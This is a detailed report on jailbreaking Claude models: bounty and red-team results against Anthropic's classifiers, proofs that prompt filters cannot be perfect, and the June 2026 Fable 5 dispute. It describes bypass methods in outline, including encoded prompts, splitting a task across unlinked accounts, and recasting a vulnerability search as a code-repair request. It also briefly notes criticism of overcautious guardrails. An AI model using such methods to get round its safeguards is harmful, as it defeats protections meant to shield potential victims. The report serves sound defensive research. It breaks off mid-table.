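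The gap between the two scores worried the researchers more than the average loss of ability reassured them. If every attack had reduced the model's ability by about the same amount, that loss might have been an unavoidable result of evading the classifiers. But one attack preserved much more ability than the other, so attackers can probably find others that preserve even more.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already measured and named this loss of ability. It reached 91% for some attacks, while at least one attack caused no loss. Attacks that succeeded more often did not consistently cause larger or smaller losses. Larger models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family lost no less ability than smaller ones, which left some hope that the loss would persist as models improved.

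The newer results from Zhu and colleagues largely remove that hope. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions, and measured what share of its normal score each model lost. To imitate a persistent attacker, they asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

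Much of the improvement came from reading disguised text more accurately, which may be why the result differs from the earlier one. Most of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, so a model that could decode it had a large advantage. The strongest automated attack in the study, which reliably got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on hard reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires knowledge. In a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. It may therefore remain harder to complete a long, difficult project through a jailbreak than to get a single question answered.

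The study tested only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and most of its jailbreaks do not beat current classifiers. Still, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to meaningfully reduce a model's abilities when they argue that it is safe to release.

### Can any filter catch everything?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a small guard and a large model mathematically. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they proved that for some models, no fast prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

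The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which keep a message hidden until someone has done a set amount of computing. The maker of a classic puzzle picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n, a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution, which unlocks the message, is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. The maker can take a shortcut by first calculating e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n.

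With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares r ten times and gets 16. The maker calculates e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4 and gets the same answer from 2⁴. In a real puzzle, t is huge and the primes are far too large to guess.

In the proof, the attacker encodes a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not have enough time to solve it.

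The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be as hard as cryptographers believe. The filter must use much less computation than the model and have no access to the model's internals. Harmless prompts must be varied enough to hide a puzzle among them. The model must look for hidden puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside.

The assumption about computing is realistic, since Anthropic's January 2026 safeguards added only about 1% to the cost of running the model. But Ball and colleagues also make an unrealistic assumption about how a model behaves. They designed the model in their proof for that purpose and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. They also argue that a filter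 imposed by an outside body, such as a regulator, would have to work on every model.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes it possible to predict from the proof what share of attacks a particular classifier will miss. The proof rules out only a fast external prompt filter that works for every possible model. The group's conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability therefore goes further than the proof.

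A second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even if they have more computing power than the model. It applies only where the harm is very hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that output filters are simple to build when harm is easy to judge. Clear instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise than such a plan.

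Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, describe a limit that applies however fast the guard is. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any possible text, an exact guard exists only when the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a text breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all software that would ever do something harmful when run is not, because no program can predict the behaviour of every other program.

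Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. The theorem also does not apply to outputs of limited length. An exact guard always exists for these in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run.

A classifier with a low average error can still be unsafe, because attackers search for the inputs it gets wrong. If an attacker accounts for a share α of all uses, obtains a forbidden output with probability σ and then causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. With one use in 100,000, a 1% chance of success and a loss of $1 billion, the expected loss is at least $100 per use, however well the classifier handles all other uses.

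### Probes, account checks and later review

The main proof applies to a filter that runs outside the model, reads only the prompt and has to decide quickly. Layered systems relax each of these conditions.

The proof does not cover probes, because they have access to the model's internals. If the model solves a puzzle that hides an instruction, its activations may reveal that instruction. The result therefore supports using probes, and Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the internals. But a probe can still be unreliable even though the proof does not apply to it, and Google's missed many attacks. An exchange classifier can also catch an attack it missed in the prompt, because a model that obeys a hidden instruction may write an openly harmful answer.

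Account checks use information that is not in the text, but they can't always detect one person using several accounts. Suppose a service receives three harmless-looking requests from three accounts, which may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that if everything the service can observe is the same in both cases, no rule can tell them apart. A probe on the model's activations doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same requests.

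Tracking works well when the service can link an attacker's requests to each other. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences in cases where it could not. None of them stopped the attacks while staying within the study's limits on false positives, which included blocking at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information. They conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

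Reviewing conversations later relaxes the time limit. A time-lock puzzle only delays a reader, and a reviewer can use as much computation on a suspicious conversation as the model did, or wait for outside evidence, such as a victim's report. Later review is most useful against an attacker who needs the model's help for weeks and can lose access partway through. It is much less useful against someone who needs only one answer, or can return under an identity that the service cannot connect to the old one.

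## How resistance to jailbreaks is tested, and what the tests found

Developers can't predict from theory how often a particular classifier will fail, so they attack their own systems and pay or invite others to do the same. They report the results using several measures, and the choice of measure can change which system looks strongest.

### What the measures count

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. It is an average, but an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

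1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 4.4%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a small variation on a failed attack will often fail too. The success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and on what they count as an attempt, which may be one message in one study and a long automated search in another.

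Anthropic uses rubric grading to decide which answers count as harmful. A model without safeguards first answers each forbidden question. Language models turn the main points of such answers into a checklist, the rubric, and then check how many of its items a jailbroken answer contains. The jailbroken answer usually counts as harmful if it gets at least half the score of the model without safeguards.

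An answer that earns half the points may give much more or much less than half the help. For example, the museum's rubric for its treasure-hunt guide might list the building, the floor, the room and the loose brick that hides the treasure. An answer that names only the building and the floor would pass despite being little use, while one that describes only the brick would fail, even though it may save a treasure hunter more time. An answer may also earn points for repeating a mistake the unguarded model made.

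Another measure is the number of serious finds per thousand queries, which allows comparison between systems that testers attacked for different lengths of time. It counts a beginner's query and an expert's query as equal effort. It can also be based on very few finds, in which case luck affects it heavily.

Defenders want to know how much effort an attack takes, and the closest measure is the number of hours before someone finds a jailbreak. That number depends on who is attacking, since a larger or more skilled group will usually find one sooner, and it often relies on the participants' own estimates. It also applies only to the person who discovers the jailbreak, since anyone who later gets a copy may need only minutes.

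### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested its classifiers on a large scale through a bounty programme that offered outsiders money for successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000.

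No participant got all ten answers, even when answers needed only half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nobody got more than six. Anthropic cautiously describes the effort as over 3,000 hours. The team's central estimate, based on usage logs and participants' reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

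A fault in the surrounding software produced one report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the software rather than the classifier, but a real attacker would have gained just as much. Cunningham and colleagues later described reliable infrastructure as a security requirement, because bugs of this kind can work as jailbreaks.

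The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result mainly shows what classifiers can achieve when their developer hardly has to consider users. For the more practical version, Anthropic reported an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, or about 440 prompts. However, a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to a defence as a person can.

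In a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two did not meet its criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

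All 339 participants had passed the first question, which shows that getting one forbidden answer is much easier than finding a method that works on every question.

Anthropic reasonably argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could retrain them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

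The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results. It regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short of the end.

### Four designs compared

While developing the January 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in similar bounty programmes, each with eight forbidden questions. They classed a find as serious if a single attack got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

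| System | Queries | Serious finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 1 |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0 |

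The rate more than halves between the first two rows, but 13 finds against 2 is weak evidence. Suppose that the two systems were equally weak, so that every query had the same chance of producing a find. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. Each of the 15 finds would then have a 24.5% chance of being a find against the exchange classifier, and the probability of two or fewer is

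0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

The three terms are the probabilities of no finds, one find and two finds. If the two systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would therefore occur about a quarter of the time.

The same calculation for the final system, which had 1 find against the old design's 13, gives about 15%. The evidence is better for the three newer designs combined. They had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and if they were no more resistant than the old design, so few finds would occur only about 4.5% of the time. All these figures assume that finds are independent, which is doubtful because someone who has found one jailbreak may well find a variant.

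For the last two designs, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight test questions, gave participants practice questions with rubrics, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer designs may be stronger than the table suggests. But the team also cut the rewards for less universal attacks, which may have discouraged people from working on attacks that only just counted as serious. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, though Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers matter much more than the model they protect.

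The ranking is less clear when measured in hours. Participants reported an average of 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks of the old design, and 100 hours for the only one of the exchange classifier. Serious finds took an average of 33 hours against the cascade of a small and a large classifier, and the single find against the final system took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum time of the four systems, but it is shorter than the cascade's average. With only one find, the minimum and the average are the same, and neither is reliable.

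Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They made 198,000 attempts, or about one every half minute, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones.

The cascade's record is a reason for caution about this result. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost three times as many as the final system faced. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the last column therefore means only that the participants in that programme found no universal jailbreak.

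### The UK institute's record

According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find for some models and subjects. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

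In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the time an expert needs to break a model. Even after this roughly 40-fold increase, an expert can break the system within a working day. The comparison covers only two models on one subject, so it is not an industry average.

Davies also reports that scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, which fits Anthropic's experience with classifiers. If he is right, a developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak merely because it is more capable.

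Attackers' tools are improving too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

### Fable 5 before its release

With Fable 5, Anthropic extended this kind of testing to cybersecurity, where an attacker often wants the model to complete a task, not just answer a question. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes test tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. It chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards, not a lack of ability.

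The largest test was a public bounty contest with Gray Swan. By 5 June 2026, it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two jailbreaks succeeded. Each worked only on one of the simpler tasks, which also had more legitimate uses, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

However, participants in this contest attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, with the same classifier and a probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data but using Opus 4.8's activations. A smaller private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. At the public contest's rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce only 0.04 successes on average, so the private result does not show whether Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8.

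Anthropic lists other caveats in the system card. Participants had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation to before a block and try something else. The private contest was short and open only to verified participants, which kept the number of attempts low.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, did not have these handicaps. It could exchange up to 400 turns with the target, rewind after a block and break a task into smaller parts. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. Because the attacker was the same each time, this comparison is the best evidence in the system card that the new safeguards made a large difference.

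The 5% figure is less informative, because a more capable attacker or a larger budget might raise it. Anthropic does not consider it a sign of significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

Outside experts got further than the bounty participants. In AISI's interim tests, red-teamers got the model to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity within hours. After about two more days, they got it to do some steps of longer tasks, but they could not reliably get it to complete them. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on whether a single answer counts as a failure or only a completed attack does.

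The testing company Trajectory Labs used the guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, one of the harder tasks. It had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then spent about five more days on the technique AISI had announced in February. That technique produced some single answers and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

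Other testers had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. A partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no help with harmful single requests. These results are compatible with AISI's quick success because developers can train a classifier on public jailbreaks. The tests therefore show that old attacks have stopped working, but not how long an expert would need to invent a new one.

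On 30 June, three weeks after the release, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures from those tests. It also reported that a retrained classifier blocked one recently reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model.

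### Fable 5.1

Anthropic revised the automated test for Fable 5.1 by removing two tasks, adding seven, improving the monitoring and running the test eight times per model. It then retested Fable 5 under the same conditions and found the two models comparably robust. Because the test changed, the new results can't be compared directly with the 5% from June.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get the model to produce a complete working exploit on its own, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that the policy allows, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit, but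 a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

Such cases are hard to score. In the June contest, participants could use other models, but an attempt counted only if the tested model did all the key intellectual work. By that standard, Fable 5.1 did not fail. A victim would care mainly about whether the attacker could have succeeded without Fable 5.1. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own, but this is not a test result.

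The remaining outside tests found little. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information for only two of the dual-use ones. In 24 further scenarios involving known vulnerabilities, it got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws, which Anthropic allows, but not to write a working exploit.

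Overall, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, the highest level on its own scale. Its example of a critical jailbreak is a universal one that is also easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. The statement therefore does not rule out serious jailbreaks that are harder to find or use.

### An independent comparison

Almost all of these results come from Anthropic or from testers it worked with. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and both Fable models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, medical advice and malware.

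All three models faced two kinds of automated attack, persuasion and adaptive search. A persuasion attack presents the request as legitimate in a single attempt, while adaptive search repeatedly revises the request in response to the model's replies. Five language models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted a jailbreak if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. The table shows how the results depend on the counting method.

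| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, at least four judges agree | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All attempts, one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| All attempts, all five judges agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
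| Cybersecurity requests only, at least four judges agree | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

By the main measure, attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule for combining the judges' verdicts, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks when one judge is enough to confirm a success. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the answers it reviewed and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%, so two studies that each relied on one judge could report success rates that differ by more than a factor of three for the same answers.

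Fable 5 did better partly because it often didn't answer. It replied to 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among answered attempts, adaptive search worked about equally often against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that most of the difference under this attack comes from how readily the model declines. That helps explain the model's behavior, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an attack works. Some of the empty replies may also have been classifier blocks, which are part of the protection.

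The gap between the two Fable models under persuasion does not depend on how often they answered. Fable 5.1 also did worse in Anthropic's own tests without a system prompt or the additional production safeguards, responding harmlessly to 94.67% of openly harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. With the Claude apps' system prompt, the two models' harmless-response rates were almost equal, at 99.53% and 99.54%.

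Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and considers the direction of the gap more reliable than its exact size. The study also did not reproduce all the safeguards of a finished product, such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which would lower the attacks' success rates.

Most of the ten categories have little to do with the cybersecurity and biology classifiers, so the overall rates mainly reflect refusal training. The last row of the table, which covers cybersecurity requests, is more relevant to the classifiers. Attacks there succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, but only 0.28% and 1.17% of the time against the two Fable models. Franco's figures can't show how much of this difference comes from the classifiers and how much from the models' training. But like the results from Anthropic's automated attacker, they show that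 Fable 5 is much harder to jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks than Opus 4.8.

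## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and how to grade a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had to switch it off worldwide that Friday. In between, a well-known hacker announced that the model's safety layer had been defeated, and researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model do security work that its classifiers should have blocked. In its account of the shutdown, Anthropic mentions only Amazon's finding. But CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that claims from Amazon and another, unnamed researcher had both alarmed the Trump administration.

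### Pliny's claim and what outsiders could check

The hacker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, wrote on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have extracted useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted several screenshots as evidence. Pliny also published what was allegedly the model's system prompt, which included instructions on its personality and tone, its classifiers and fallback, and when it should refuse.

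The system prompt may well be genuine, but reading it does not bypass the classifiers, so the jailbreak claim depends on the screenshots.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had only gotten the model to continue after a refusal, which is a long-known weakness of nearly all language models and does not disable the classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said a wider review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

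Fallback may explain the outputs from another model. At the time, the Claude apps passed blocked requests about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. Someone sending many prompts might not notice which model had answered, and a screenshot of a fallback answer would show that the classifier had worked. This is a guess, because SecurityWeek does not report which model wrote those outputs.

Outsiders could compare the text in the screenshots with textbooks and websites to see whether it was already public. But a screenshot doesn't prove which model produced an answer or how the classifiers responded to it. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days, so it had the records to settle both points, while everyone else had to trust either Pliny or the company. The review of recent use could find only misuse that Anthropic's reviewers or automated tools recognised, and a jailbreak that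 evaded the classifiers might also go undetected in the review.

The public evidence shows that Pliny got round some of Fable 5's refusals, which Anthropic does not dispute, but nobody has shown that Pliny got dangerous material past the classifiers. Some commentators nevertheless treated the matter as settled. Schneier on Security wrote that the restriction on using Fable 5 for cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* was a little more careful, writing that a jailbreak had "apparently" happened shortly after the release.

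### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

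The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to do a security review but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several steps.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so requests to find flaws and requests to fix them use the same ability, but the safeguards blocked one and allowed the other. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws. Anthropic's rules treat known flaws differently from flaws that other models would miss, but someone who asks for repairs to a file may not know which kind it contains, and the classifier doesn't distinguish between them either.

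Anthropic's descriptions of the report changed slightly. On 12 June, it wrote that it had seen a demonstration of the technique finding "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches. The exploit code may have been one of those scripts, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. The exploit code matters because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block the writing of exploits.

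### The directive of 12 June

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

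As Kahn explains, US export controls treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

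Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a phone call with the White House. According to Kahn, it is not publicly known exactly why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks.

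### The government's case

The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the administration's AI czar. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the post he wrote on X the day after the directive. He said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand.

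According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls, which it would lift once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by any reasonable definition. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

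The news outlet Semafor reported another possible motive. Its source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which might let the group copy the model's abilities. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from China. If the suspicion did play a part, some of the government's concern was about who could reach Mythos, which Fable 5's classifiers do not control.

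### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. It had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist, and it predicted that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Its main evidence was a comparison with other models. In the weeks after the directive, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic therefore called the technique a borderline case that had exposed only routine defensive work.

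Sacks and Anthropic disagreed largely because Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while Sacks judged it by the abilities the guardrails were meant to restrict. His worry has some basis, because Anthropic itself wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the best human experts. A bypass that unlocked those abilities would have been very serious.

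However, neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything in Amazon's report that comes close to this. An official could still reasonably suspect that if such a simple change of request worked, a determined attacker would get further. The tests before launch are better evidence on that question, because skilled testers spent far longer trying and found no universal jailbreak.

### The critics

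Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Adobe signed it. They argued that the controls took a valuable tool away from defenders while other models, including Chinese ones, offered similar help. Moussouris joked about printing Amazon's prompt on a T-shirt and labelling it a munition, as campaigners against export controls on encryption did with code in the 1990s.

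The letter has two weaknesses. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. They also wrote that models like Mythos are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Kahn adds that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated environments that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. But the signatories only needed to claim that other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, and Anthropic's tests support that.

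Other critics focused on the process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export controls on AI models may sometimes be justified, but said they need clear rules and consistent standards. He asked whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. CyberScoop noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. But Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration resented Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer because it saw her as a "radical Democrat".

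The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, but he and Sacks both wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic to act and that Anthropic had not complied. Sacks thought Anthropic was refusing to fix a dangerous fault, while Mowshowitz thought there was nothing to fix, since GPT-5.5 would produce the same outputs without any bypass.

Other critics thought Anthropic's safeguards were too strict. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while attackers keep working.

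### The return of Fable 5

Willison (2026), citing Axios, noted that senior members of Anthropic's security and safeguards teams were due to meet the Commerce Department in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had removed the controls after a review of its national security concerns. Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

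By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one.

Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that she was too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed. She was right to expect a drawback, since the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Safeguards also got in the way of people studying the dispute. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 was asked for recent research on jailbreaks during the article's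 preparation, the system switched to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. Both sides could feel vindicated, because Anthropic had supplied the patch Sacks asked for but still maintained that the patched behaviour had been harmless. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was.

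### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed such a measure when it announced the model's return, and published an early draft soon afterwards. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors start by scoring the jailbreak on four axes:

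| Axis | What assessors judge | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
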